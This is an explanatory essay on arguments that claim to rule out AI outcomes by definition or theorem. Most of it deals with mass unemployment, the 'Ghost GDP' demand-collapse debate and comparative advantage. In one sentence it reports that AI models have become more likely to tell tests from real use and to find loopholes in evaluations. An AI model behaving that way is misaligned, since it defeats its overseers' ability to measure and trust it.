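# Arguments that rule out AI outcomes by definition, and where they fail

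## How a formula or a definition can rule something out

Some arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) are meant to rule out an outcome before anyone gathers evidence about it. They start from an accounting equation, a mathematical theorem, a physical limit or the meaning of a word. People have argued this way that AI cannot cause a collapse in spending, that no machine can match human intelligence, and that nobody can ever make advanced AI safe. Such arguments sometimes work, and both optimists and pessimists use them.

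Perpetual motion is the standard example of something a formula successfully rules out. In 1980 the inventor Joseph Newman applied for a US patent on a generator that would put out more energy than it took in. *Newman v. Quigg* (Jackson, 1988), the court ruling on the dispute, recounts how the Patent Office's Board of Appeals turned him down in 1982. The Board accepted that a skilled worker could build the motor from the drawings, and it did not look for a faulty part. It reasoned that if the output exceeded the input, Newman could feed some of it back and run the machine forever with no source of energy, which the laws of thermodynamics forbid. In 1986 the National Bureau of Standards tested one of the machines, took 77 measurements and found efficiencies between 27 and 77 per cent. Newman's side objected that the testers had filtered out spikes of current that might matter. A test can always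 leave something out in this way, whereas conservation of energy covers every form of energy.

A similar-looking argument appears in *The Parable of Hemlock* (Yudkowsky, 2008), where bystanders watch Socrates drink poison. A philosophy student assures them that it will kill him, because all men are mortal by definition and Socrates is a man. When Socrates survives, the student concludes just as confidently that he is not a man. Both inferences are valid. But if mortality is part of the definition of "man", nobody can know that Socrates is a man until he has died, even if he has other human traits, such as speaking Greek. A valid syllogism holds in every possible world, including those where hemlock is harmless, so its validity is no evidence about which of those worlds we live in.

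Why does one argument work and the other fail? Conservation of energy is a discovery about nature. Einstein (1919), in *What Is the Theory of Relativity?*, described thermodynamics as starting from the "universally experienced fact that perpetual motion is impossible" and working out what every process must therefore satisfy. A great many failed machines stand behind that fact, and every physical law found since agrees with it. Behind "mortal by definition" there is only a decision about a word. (There are perfectly good reasons to expect hemlock to kill Socrates. They concern human biochemistry.)

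In *Arguing "By Definition"* (2008), Yudkowsky complicates the example by supposing that someone has seen Socrates out in the fields with herbalists, perhaps preparing an antidote. It then makes sense to discuss coniine, the alkaloid in hemlock that paralyses the muscles. Anyone who keeps repeating that humans are mortal by definition is asking the others to forget about the herbalists. Yudkowsky thinks people say "by definition" when a doubt has come up that they would rather not discuss. He admits that he has no statistics for this and that he has also seen sound uses of the phrase.

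### Identities, theorems and definitions

An identity is an equation that is true because of how people define its terms. National accountants, for instance, define total output and total income so that the two are always equal. No evidence could overturn that, but the identity rules out very little. It excludes an output of 100 with an income of 80, yet it allows both to be 100 or both to drop to 50. An argument that rules out a slump also needs a claim about what causes output and income to change. A conservation law can look like an identity on paper, with energy in on one side and energy out plus energy stored on the other. But physicists can measure those quantities separately, and the equation could have turned out false.

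A theorem is a statement proved from stated assumptions, and it is guaranteed to hold only where those assumptions do. Pythagoras's theorem holds for triangles on a flat surface but fails for large triangles on a globe. People can still learn a good deal from a theorem when its assumptions hold. Yudkowsky's example is whether 29,384,209 is a prime number. The rules of arithmetic already fix the answer, but nobody knows it before doing the work.

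Most of the theorems that matter for AI arguments are impossibility theorems, which show that nobody can solve a certain problem as stated. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected several dozen of them and found that some are too specific to apply widely or rely on implicit assumptions. For example, a well-known limit on how far any controller can restrain a system comes with the condition "under perfect information and infinite speed". The claim that nobody can explain an advanced AI system, which they list as unproven, depends on treating an explanation as a proof, although doctors and engineers routinely explain things without proving them.

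A definition is certain because it is a choice about how to use a word. If someone decides that only living things can count as intelligent, then no computer is intelligent by that definition, but the definition doesn't change what any computer does.

### The linking premise

Einstein (1921) argued in *Geometry and Experience*, a lecture to the Prussian Academy of Sciences, that as far as the propositions of mathematics are certain, "they do not refer to reality". Euclid's geometry, taken alone, concerns points and lines that have only the properties the axioms give them. To predict how actual measuring rods behave, we have to add the claim that solid bodies fit together as Euclid's figures do. That claim belongs to physics and can be false. Einstein credited general relativity to treating it as open to test, because he had noticed that rigid bodies in a rotating frame of reference do not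 follow Euclid's rules. Euclid's proofs were still valid, but the claim that they apply to rods had failed.

Such a claim is a linking premise: the further step, often unstated, that connects a true formula or definition to a conclusion about something real. In outline, the arguments run like this:

1. Formula F is true wherever conditions C hold.
2. Conditions C hold for system S, and the terms in F stand for the things in S that people care about.
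3. Where F is true, outcome O cannot happen.
4. Therefore O cannot happen in S.

Step 2 is the linking premise. People tend to defend step 1, which hardly anyone disputes, and hurry past step 2.

A correct physical law does not rule out a machine that fails to meet the law's conditions. In the 1760s James Cox built a clock that nobody had to wind, and he mistakenly called it a perpetual motion machine. The clock contained a mercury barometer, and changes in air pressure kept its spring coiled. A sceptic could have argued that an isolated system never gains energy, that friction steadily uses up whatever a clock has stored, and that Cox's clock must therefore stop. The physics would have been right, but the conclusion would have been wrong because the clock was not isolated.

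Newman offered a similar defense, saying that his machine turned a little of its own matter into energy, in line with Einstein's equation E = mc². Jackson records the Board's answer that the claimed result was impossible unless the device converted some of its mass, and that Newman had supplied neither evidence that it did nor any account of how to make it do so. So even in this textbook success, applying the law was not enough, because somebody also had to ask whether the machine had a hidden supply of energy. Under the Board's rule, an examiner need only point out the conflict with known science, and the applicant must then show either that no conflict exists or that the science is mistaken. That seems a fair way to divide the work when the law is as well tested as this one.

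People can protect almost any formula from contrary evidence by changing other claims instead. The mathematician Henri Poincaré pointed out that experience tests geometry and physics only together, so one can keep Euclid's geometry whatever the observations and change the physics. Einstein conceded that Poincaré was right in principle. The philosophy student protects his formula the same way when he removes Socrates from the list of men. But a statement protected this way no longer predicts anything by itself.

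### Four questions

Four questions separate the sound arguments of this kind from the unsound ones:

1. Is the formula true, and under what assumptions?
2. What links it to the outcome claimed for AI?
3. Do the assumptions hold there?
4. Would the same argument rule out something that exists?

An argument that fails on the last question proves too much. Scott Alexander's blog post *Proving Too Much* (2013) gives the example of the claim that nobody can be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God. By the same reasoning, nobody could disbelieve in Bigfoot. Arguments about AI can be checked against the human brain, a physical object of limited size that learns from limited experience and makes many mistakes. If an argument implies that no such object can be intelligent, the argument contains a mistake.

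Alexander likes this test because it takes seconds, while finding the faulty step can take hours. One of his readers, Oscar Cunningham, noted that it shows that an argument has a flaw but not where the flaw is. Another, Gilbert, objected that the test always relies on an analogy, which may be bad. Perhaps brains have some property that computers lack, and the argument depends on that property. Someone therefore still has to find the faulty step. Cunningham also quoted a distinction from the book *Good and Real* between invalidating an argument and countering it. Invalidating an argument removes one reason for believing its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. If a proof that AI cannot cause mass unemployment is flawed, the flaw is not evidence that mass unemployment is coming.

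### Why people argue this way

These arguments take little effort and need no forecast. Predicting what AI will do to employment requires guessing how capable the systems will become, what they will cost, how fast firms will adopt them and what new jobs will appear, but an accounting identity appears to make those guesses unnecessary.

Saving effort can be a good reason to reject a claim without examining the argument for it. On 3 May 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris resolved to stop examining attempts to trisect the angle, build perpetual motion machines, or square the circle, that is, construct a square with exactly the area of a given circle. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, a history of the decision, counts more than three hundred circle-squaring papers since 1686. The paper that finally prompted the decision came from a valet of the duke of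 Orléans, who had derived a value of 256/81 for π by assuming that the square root of a quantity is one eighth of it. The Academy could reject his result without reading his calculations, because 256/81 is about 3.160 and Archimedes had shown some two thousand years earlier that π is less than 3 1/7, or about 3.143.

In 1775, the Academy had no proof that squaring the circle was impossible. It had partial results, including Johann Heinrich Lambert's proof that π is irrational, and seventy years of reading papers that were all wrong. Ferdinand Lindemann completed the impossibility proof in the nineteenth century. D'Alembert led the members who favoured a ban, while others hoped to educate the circle-squarers. The ban was right, and a mistake would have done little harm, since a paper wrongly ignored could have found readers elsewhere. An argument that wrongly dismisses a danger from AI could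 do much more harm.

Such an argument is safest when the other side has already granted the linking premise. In *Perpetual Motion Beliefs* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls a man who believed that his system of wheels and gears would produce thrust without pushing against anything, and who had a spreadsheet meant to prove it. The spreadsheet used classical mechanics, in which momentum is provably conserved, so Yudkowsky could know that it contained an error without looking at the spreadsheet. Arguments from physical limits on computing have some of the same force.

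### The outcomes in dispute

Mass unemployment would mean that a large share of the people who want paid work cannot find it. Economists disagree about how far AI will move the economy toward this, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Some expect new jobs to offset the losses, and others think widespread automation could greatly reduce both employment and wages. The report found no effect on overall employment in the evidence available by the end of 2025, but it found some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

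Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the nearer milestone, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI differ, and some impossibility arguments depend on which one the author chooses. It is also hard to judge whether a system "matches" people, because the abilities of AI systems are uneven, or "jagged", as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them. A system can beat experts on a hard exam and then make mistakes on a simple task.

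The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also defines loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This definition concerns what people can still do about a system and doesn't mention malice, consciousness or a will to power. In February 2026, the report concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities such a scenario would require, though models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations.

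### How language models and agents work

Most of the disputes concern language models, which are neural networks, or large webs of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In pretraining, developers have the network go through an enormous amount of text, repeatedly predicting the next piece, or token. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the connections slightly. The network learns whatever patterns help it predict, including grammar and facts that nobody programmed in.

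Developers then train the model further, by having it imitate chosen examples or through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a score raises or lowers the chance of similar answers later. The score can come from human preferences or, for mathematics and computer code, from an automatic check that the answer is correct. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps on hard problems. An agent is a language model running inside software that lets it act in steps. It might search the web, run a program, look at the result and decide what to try next, using a memory to keep track. A proof of a limit on language models may cover only the bare network producing one token, or it may also cover the network with its tools and its chance to try again.

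Two terms from computer science come up repeatedly in such proofs: "intractable" and "worst case". A problem is intractable if a computer could solve it in principle, but the work required grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. For example, if a program must try every possible selection from a list of items, each extra item doubles the work, and 100 items give about 10³⁰ selections. Proofs of intractability usually concern the worst case, which is the hardest instance of a problem, and the instances people meet in practice may be much easier.

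How far apart the two can lie is clear from an example in lecture notes by Grigoryan (2026), *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*. Suppose that a learner must choose from some family of possible models, and let *d* be the size of the largest set of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Theorists have proved that in the worst case the learner needs a number of examples *N* that grows at least in proportion to *d*/*ε* to bring its error rate down to *ε*:

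*N* ≥ *c* × *d*/*ε*, for some constant *c*.

For a neural network, *d* grows roughly with the number of adjustable connections. Ignoring the constant, a network with a billion connections and a target error of 1 per cent would need about 100 billion examples. Yet OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, generalises from far fewer distinct examples than its size would suggest. The theorem is correct, but it allows for the worst-case pattern that the network could represent, while training tends to settle on simple ones.

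Worst cases still matter, because an attacker will look for the hardest instance of a problem even if a student learning from ordinary data would seldom run into it. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that people who work on safety look for worst-case guarantees and model them as a game against an ideal adversary.

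## National accounts and the claim that AI cannot cause a collapse in demand

In February 2026, *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), a piece of speculative fiction by the investment research firm Citrini Research, unsettled the US stock market. It takes the form of an investment memo dated 30 June 2028, when US unemployment has just reached 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 share index is 38 per cent below its peak. The crisis happens because AI works very well. Companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the resulting profits on more AI. The laid-off workers spend less, so firms that sell to consumers lose revenue and cut more staff to protect their margins. Citrini called this a feedback loop "with no natural brake", though it presented the memo as a scenario and not a prediction.

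The memo also introduced the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts "but never circulates through the real economy". GDP, or gross domestic product, is the total value of what a country produces in a period. Citrini imagined a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota doing work that 10,000 people in Manhattan used to do. Those people spent their salaries, but machines buy no discretionary goods.

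The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, replied that Ghost GDP does not exist. Every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to someone, so whoever owns the chips in North Dakota has the money. If labour's share of income fell from 56 to 46 per cent, the other ten points would go to the owners of capital, who would consume some and save the rest, and their savings would finance investment. Albrecht noted that technology companies in Citrini's own story are still investing heavily in data centres. Consumption would therefore have to collapse while investment boomed, which he thought the accounting identity made impossible.

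The trading firm Citadel Securities replied with a similar argument, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Citadel argued that the scenario would require labour income to collapse and the owners of capital to spend none of their income. In practice, firms reinvest profits or distribute them, governments tax them, and shareholders spend them.

### Why output equals income

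Statisticians can add up a country's output by looking at who bought it:

*Y* = *C* + *I* + *G* + (*X* − *M*)

Here *C* is household consumption, *I* is investment in things like buildings, equipment and software, *G* is what the government buys, *X* is exports and *M* is imports. The formula subtracts imports because the other terms include imported goods. When an American company buys a chip from Taiwan, investment and imports go up by the same amount, and US output does not change.

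They can also look at who received the money:

*Y* = wages and benefits + profits + everything else

"Everything else" covers rent, interest, taxes on production and an allowance for wear on equipment. The total on this side is called gross domestic income.

To see why the two totals match, take a firm that sells $100 of software. It pays $60 in wages and $10 for electricity, and the remaining $30 is profit. The electricity company in turn pays its $10 to its own workers, suppliers and owners. If we keep following the payments, the whole $100 ends up as somebody's income, because profit simply means whatever is left over. Unsold goods do not break the rule either. If a factory makes $100 of shoes and sells $80, accountants treat the other $20 as the factory's investment in its own stock. (In practice the government estimates the two totals from different data and publishes a small discrepancy,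 which is measurement error and not missing money.)

The national accounting identity rules out Ghost GDP if the phrase means output that is nobody's income. It also rules out a year in which measured output rises while consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports all fall.

The accounting identity does not rule out an investment boom alongside a collapse in consumption. In an economy without government or trade, if consumption falls from 70 to 60 while investment rises from 30 to 35, output drops from 100 to 95 and the accounts still balance. But Albrecht was right that the memo never explains where the money goes. Citrini describes a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. If its sales hold up, the $15 million it saves is extra profit, and the effect on everyone else depends on what the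 owners do with it.

### Planned and realised saving

Suppose, again without government or trade, that people consume 0.7 of whatever income they receive. Then *Y* = 0.7*Y* + *I*, which rearranges to:

*Y* = *I* / 0.3

If firms invest 30, output is 100. If they invest only 20, output is about 67, of which people consume about 47. Output is a third lower in the second case, but it equals income in both. The identity doesn't determine how much firms invest or the share of income people consume (0.7 here), and the level of output depends on both.

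Albrecht also remarks that savings finance investment. In this simple economy, saving is income minus consumption and investment is output minus consumption, so the two are always equal in the accounts. But households decide how much to save and firms decide how much to invest, and nothing guarantees that their plans agree.

Start from an output of 100 with planned investment of 30, and let households decide to consume only 0.6 of their income. They buy 60, firms buy the 30 they had planned to, and goods worth 10 stay on the shelves. The accountants record those goods as investment, so realised saving and realised investment are both 40. But the firms never wanted the extra stock. They cut production, incomes fall, and the economy settles at 30/0.4 = 75, where households save 30. They tried to save more and ended up saving the same amount out of a smaller income. (A data centre cannot put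 unused computing time on a shelf. If it has no customers it stands idle, and the spare capacity never enters GDP at all.)

The same arithmetic applies to Albrecht's numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that workers spend 90 per cent of their income and owners spend 40 per cent. With labour's share at 56 per cent, consumption is 68 per cent of income, and investment of 32 gives an output of 100. If labour's share drops to 46 per cent, consumption falls to 63 per cent of income. Output then falls to about 86 if investment stays at 32, but stays at 100 if investment rises to 37. So Citrini and Albrecht disagree mainly about whether anyone will spend those five extra units.

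Some of the memo's critics saw this. In *On that AI "doom loop"*, a note to clients of the consultancy Capital Economics, Shearing (2026) thought that Citrini had overstated the danger. If AI wipes out travel agencies, for example, their former customers keep the money they would have paid in fees. But he saw a plausible risk that a few technology firms would collect most of the gains and save them, which would reduce demand and therefore income across the economy.

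### Ricardo and Malthus on gluts

Economists have argued for two centuries about whether demand can fall short across a whole economy. After the Napoleonic wars ended in 1815, British trade slumped and merchants struggled to sell their stocks. Thomas Malthus thought such a general glut was possible. He argued that workers could not buy everything they made, because their wages came to less than its value, and that capitalists would rather save than spend. Somebody else had to consume the difference, and Malthus suggested landlords and their servants.

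David Ricardo, following the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, replied that people produce in order to buy. A capitalist who saves money invests it or lends it to someone who will, and the investor uses it to pay builders and machine-makers. Ricardo concluded that an economy could produce too many hats but not too much of everything.

Ricardo's reasoning works for barter, where anyone who offers one good is asking for another. John Stuart Mill pointed out in an essay published in 1844 that with money, a person can sell today and keep the cash. If many people do that at once, goods of nearly every kind go unsold. Most economists sided with Ricardo until the 1930s, when John Maynard Keynes revived Malthus's argument.

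Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, sides with Ricardo about AI. He answers "No" to the question in the title of Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026). He invokes Say's law, but only after giving reasons to think that people won't hoard their money. He argues that the new goods would be too attractive to put off buying, and that falling prices would make everyone's existing cash worth more (the Pigou effect). The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could also still create money that people would want to invest. These are claims about behaviour, so they could be wrong, but unlike a definition, they bear on whether demand could collapse.

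Cowen argues that AI owners cannot earn billions from large numbers of new goods unless prices are low enough for most people to buy plenty of them, since the revenue has to come from somewhere. This does not follow, because the revenue could come from other companies or from a rich minority.

### Prices as a brake

Albrecht also argued, separately from the identity, that prices are a natural brake on Citrini's spiral. When AI makes a service cheap to supply, its price falls and people buy more of it, or spend what they save on something else. Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, gives the example of a married couple, both nurses, in Citrini's 2028. Like most workers in the scenario, they still have their jobs, and they gain as consumers from the rise in productivity. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, expects such people to spend enough extra to make up for those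 who spend less. He could not think of an economic crisis caused by technological disruption of an industry. The technology boom of the 1990s brought a recession only when it ended.

Citadel argued that replacing office workers on Citrini's scale would take vastly more computing than firms use now. If the extra demand raised the price of computing until AI cost more than a person for some task, firms would stop replacing people at that task.

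Falling prices limit unemployment more when customers respond by buying much more. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reports simulations of a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for jobs. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity of demand was 1.5, meaning that a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by about 1.5 per cent. With an elasticity of 4, it rose by only 0.7 points because firms grew enough to keep most of their staff. AI ended up doing about a third of the work in both cases.

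Falling prices also support demand better when only one price falls than when most do. If tax advice gets cheaper while incomes stay the same, clients are better off. If most prices and wages fall together, debts do not shrink with them and become harder to repay. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) calculates that for a borrower whose income is one and a half times their loan payments, a permanent 20 per cent cut in income raises the yearly chance of default from about 2 to 18 per cent. Chen allows that the benefit of cheaper goods could outweigh lost wages, particularly where firms compete hard and pass their savings on.

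Albrecht grants that panics and downward spirals happen, but he regards them as exceptions and says anyone who predicts one needs to explain specifically why the usual dampening fails. The economist Noah Smith makes a similar complaint in his Noahpinion post *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*. He says Citrini had no explicit model, so nobody could see what it was assuming. Smith can imagine an AI boom crashing the economy, but he thinks it unlikely and believes governments would know how to respond.

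### Models of AI and demand

Within weeks, researchers had published explicit models. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, divide the population into workers, who spend everything they earn, and capitalists, who own all the capital and save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Wages adjust slowly. AI increases the share of tasks that machines perform, which in this model is also capital's share of income, *J*. Since workers spend their whole share, output has to satisfy:

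*Y* = (capitalists' consumption + investment) / *J*

This is the earlier example with *J* in place of 0.3. If the central bank holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) fixed, the top of the fraction does not change, so output falls as *J* rises. In Fornaro and Wolf's numerical example, *J* rises from 0.40 to 0.43. By this formula, output falls by about 7 per cent even though the economy could produce 10 per cent more than before.

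If the central bank instead adjusts interest rates to maintain full employment, the same advance in AI produces a boom. Maintaining full employment could be difficult for two reasons. Early on, it requires lower real wages, and since employers rarely cut pay in money terms, prices have to rise. Later, weak spending by workers lowers the interest rate that full employment requires, perhaps below zero, where central banks have little room to cut. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, and they stress that they are not predicting a slump. A central bank is unlikely to ignore rising unemployment, so the more realistic danger is that rates are already close to zero when unemployment starts to rise.

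Governments could also tax the excess profits and spend the money, as Shearing proposes. He notes that they acted on a very large scale during the pandemic. In Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), Simone Lenzu of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York says that fast growth can be hard to interpret. It could mean that demand is overheating or that AI has raised what the economy can produce, and the data can look the same either way for years.

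Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, ask why firms would keep replacing workers if they could all see that they were losing customers. In their model, *N* identical firms sell in one market. Replacing a worker saves a firm *s* and reduces spending in that market by *ℓ*, but all *N* firms share the loss, so the firm itself bears only *ℓ*/*N*. It automates a fraction (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, where *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder. The fraction that would maximise the firms' combined profits is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. If the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3, *s* is 0.7. If workers also spend half their income in this market and recover 30 per cent of any lost wages, *ℓ* is 0.35. With many competitors, no firm gains by holding back alone, and each automates about twice as much as would maximise their combined profits.

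The result assumes that owners spend none of their profits in this market. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption, the gap narrows. In the version where all tasks are equally easy to automate, the problem disappears once owners spend at least *ℓ*/*s* of their profits there, which is half with the numbers above. (If *ℓ* is larger than *s*, no amount is enough.) If displaced workers move into better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. The basic model also has only one market, so money that people spend elsewhere counts as lost. Each firm makes the same quantity of goods throughout, so weaker spending lowers the price without changing production, and the model therefore covers wasteful automation but not a slump in output.

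Chen's model is the closest to Citrini's memo. He redefines Ghost GDP as output growth minus labour income growth, which can be positive without breaking any identity. In his model, labour's share of income falls as AI replaces people and as weak sales push firms to automate further, and it recovers as new kinds of work appear. If new work appears fast enough, the share holds steady. If it doesn't, the share settles at a lower level as long as AI improves more slowly than a certain threshold. If AI improves faster than that, the share spirals towards zero. But the short proof in the main text does not support that threshold. In its stability formula, replacing workers faster makes labour's share more stable, the opposite of what Chen concludes.

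*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) gives a milder range of outcomes. Labour's share of income settles at about 40 per cent if no new tasks appear, and about 60 per cent if new tasks balance the automated ones.

### "Who will buy the goods?"

Conversely, some people argue that full automation can never happen because nobody could buy the goods. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas asks who will buy the extra output if AI does most of the work and wages collapse, and whether firms will keep investing if they expect weak sales. He pictures an island with 100 workers and 10 owners of capital, where everyone lives on fish and coconuts.

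It is a good question, but turning it into a proof of impossibility requires assuming that only wage earners buy things, and the identity contradicts that assumption. If wages are zero, the owners' income equals total output, so they can afford all of it. They may not want all the fish, since ten people cannot eat enough for 110, but they could move machines from fishing to building houses, boats and more machines. Of an output of 100, the owners might consume 20 and invest 80. The former workers would starve without another source of food, but production could continue.

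The argument also proves too much, because production doesn't always depend on a mass consumer market. Egypt's pharaohs built pyramids without a mass market for them. Today's chip-makers sell mostly to other companies, and in Citrini's memo they still report record revenues while consumers cut back.

Owners who have all the manufactured goods they want may still compete for things that machines cannot make more of, such as land. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models such an economy, in which income from assets returns as demand for a good in fixed supply. That would keep money circulating, though much of it would only raise the price of the land.

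AI systems might do some of the buying themselves. An agent that runs a company's budget and orders a power station creates the same demand as a human manager who orders one. But GDP counts a purchase only if it falls under one of the four components of spending. A new power station counts as investment, but the electricity that runs today's AI service is an input, and GDP counts only the final service. A summary of the memo in *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought* describes AI destroying jobs without "buying anything outside the sector". That would be strange, because data centres need concrete, cables and electricians.

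None of this guarantees that investment will fill the gap. Albrecht quotes another economist as saying that investing in AI only makes sense if somebody has the income to buy what it produces. Owners who doubt that may prefer to hold cash. But a shortage of customers need not stop automation. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms keep replacing workers even though they can all see sales falling.

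### Investment and labour's share so far

So far, investment has filled the gap. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes AI-related capital spending as giving exceptional support to US demand. Labour's share of income has been falling since long before AI agents existed. Employee pay and benefits made up 51.4 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2025, down from 58 per cent in 1980, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). Corporate profits' share rose from 7.2 to 11.7 per cent over the same period. If labour still had its 1980 share, employees would receive about $2 trillion more a year.

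Total income has therefore grown faster than pay since 1980. By Chen's definition, the United States has had Ghost GDP for much of that time, yet its economy has grown. Something similar happened in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when output per person rose while wages stagnated. Economists call this period Engels' pause, and Lichtenberg notes that some see a parallel today. A gradual fall in labour's share is evidently not enough to cause a slump, but the crisis Citrini describes takes only two years.

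We cannot tell from the figures what would happen if investment fell while labour's share was this low. Lenzu points out that in the third quarter of 2025 the largest US technology firms spent more on investment than they earned from operations, for the first time. Late that year they raised over $100 billion in new debt, much of it in expectation of productivity gains. In the 1990s Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, bet correctly that information technology was expanding what the economy could produce, but the dot-com crash still happened.

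## Comparative advantage and the claim that people will always have well-paid work

In the same reply to Citrini, Albrecht made another argument that does not depend on how much anyone spends. He wrote that even if AI is better than people at every cognitive task, people still have a comparative advantage in something, and that this is "a mathematical necessity, not a hopeful guess". The mathematics goes back to David Ricardo, who used it in 1817 to explain why countries trade.

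In Ricardo's example, 100 English workers need a year to make a batch of cloth, and 120 need a year to make a batch of wine. Portugal needs 90 workers for the cloth and 80 for the wine, so it is better at both. But the workers who make a batch of wine in Portugal could have made only 80/90, or about 0.89, of a batch of cloth instead, while those who make a batch in England could have made 1.2 batches of cloth. If Portugal trades a batch of wine for a batch of English cloth, it gets the cloth for the work of 80 people instead of 90, and England gets the wine for the work of 100 instead of 120.

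The opportunity cost of making a good is what the producer gives up to make it. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it can make that good at a lower opportunity cost than others can. With two producers and two goods, each producer has a comparative advantage in one good, unless one producer is better at making both by exactly the same factor.

### From a task to a wage

Albrecht supposes that AI is 100 times as productive as a person at coding and 10 times as productive at in-person care. An AI would then take six minutes to provide the care that a person provides in an hour, and in those six minutes it could do coding that would take a person ten hours. A person who provides the same care gives up only one hour of their own coding, so people have the comparative advantage in care.

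Albrecht adds that wages may fall, and that lower wages are what make people competitive. To see how far they could fall, we need the price of AI. Let an hour of it cost *r*. In that hour the AI does ten person-hours of care, so a customer who doesn't mind who provides the care will pay a person no more than *r*/10 an hour. If care paid less than *r*/100, people would switch to coding, where they can earn that much. The hourly wage *w* therefore lies in this range:

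*r*/100 ≤ *w* ≤ *r*/10

If there aren't enough people to provide all the care, AI does some of it too and the wage is exactly *r*/10. So a person can earn up to $50 an hour when an AI-hour costs $500, but only up to 10 cents when it costs $1. Ricardo's theorem is true in both cases. It guarantees people a task, but the pay depends on *r*.

A person earning 10 cents an hour would not necessarily be poor, because prices would also be low. At $1 per AI-hour, the code a person writes in an hour costs one cent, so an hour of care buys ten times as much code as the carer could have written in that time. If people needed only care and code, AI could not make them worse off, because they could always ignore it and produce both themselves.

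But people also need food, which takes land and energy that the owners of AI may want for something else. Suppose the land needed to feed one person for a day could be rented to a solar farm supplying a data centre for $5. Ten hours of care work at 10 cents an hour would earn $1, which would not buy a day's food. The serious disagreement is about goods like food, which AI might not make cheaper.

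### The scarcity of computing power

Noah Smith gives the best-known reason to expect AI to stay expensive. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 Noahpinion post that he republished with clarifications in 2026, he accepts that AI may one day do everything better than people. But AI needs computing power, or compute, and human work doesn't. Suppose a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces only $200. Using the compute for medicine instead of engineering would still produce $1,000 less, so the human treats the patient.

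The example works because engineering work worth $2,000 is still undone for lack of compute. If there were so much compute that its next best use was worth only $50, the AI would see the patient. A human doctor, who does a fifth as much, could then charge no more than $10.

When readers told Smith that compute would become very cheap, he answered that his argument would hold however abundant it became. He said a richer society would always find more valuable uses for compute, so the opportunity cost of using it would keep rising. That is a forecast about demand, and it doesn't follow from comparative advantage.

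Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, works out when the comparative advantage argument would be correct. In his model, AI solves a problem worth 1 with probability *z*. Turning a messy need into a task that AI can attempt costs *C*, which includes specifying the job and checking the result. If *C* is less than *z*, firms keep creating tasks until compute is scarce, and compute rents for *z* − *C*, or 0.5 when *z* is 0.8 and *C* is 0.3. If *C* is at least as large as *z*, firms stop creating tasks. Once there is more compute than tasks, spare compute is free, and if the AI can work without a person, everyone who knows less than it does loses their job.

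Even scarce compute may not protect wages. The cost of replacing a worker is the price of compute times the amount the job takes, and better software keeps reducing that amount. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks had been falling five- to tenfold a year. A September 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the fall at about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a job that costs $500 an hour to do with AI today would cost about $38 next year and 23 cents in three years.

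Benchmark tasks are easier to automate than jobs. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two that led its capabilities index, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Smith's argument also requires demand for AI chips to exceed supply, and it still does.

Supply is growing quickly, though. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Raising and educating a worker takes about two decades, but a trained model can run on any suitable chip that is available. The United States has about 160 million workers, and Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the most capable models, or billions using efficient open ones.

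### Horses

Ricardo's theorem also applies to horses. *You are not a horse* (2026), a later Economic Forces piece by Albrecht, reports that the US horse population grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, even as the railways expanded. Then tractors and motor vehicles took over nearly all of the horses' work. By 1960 the population was 85 per cent below its peak, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, which concludes that no economic law rules out permanent mass unemployment once AGI exists.

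Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in some kind of hauling in 1960. But a horse needs feed, stabling and somebody's time, and most horses' work was no longer worth what these cost. If comparative advantage were enough to guarantee a living, most horses would still have earned their keep.

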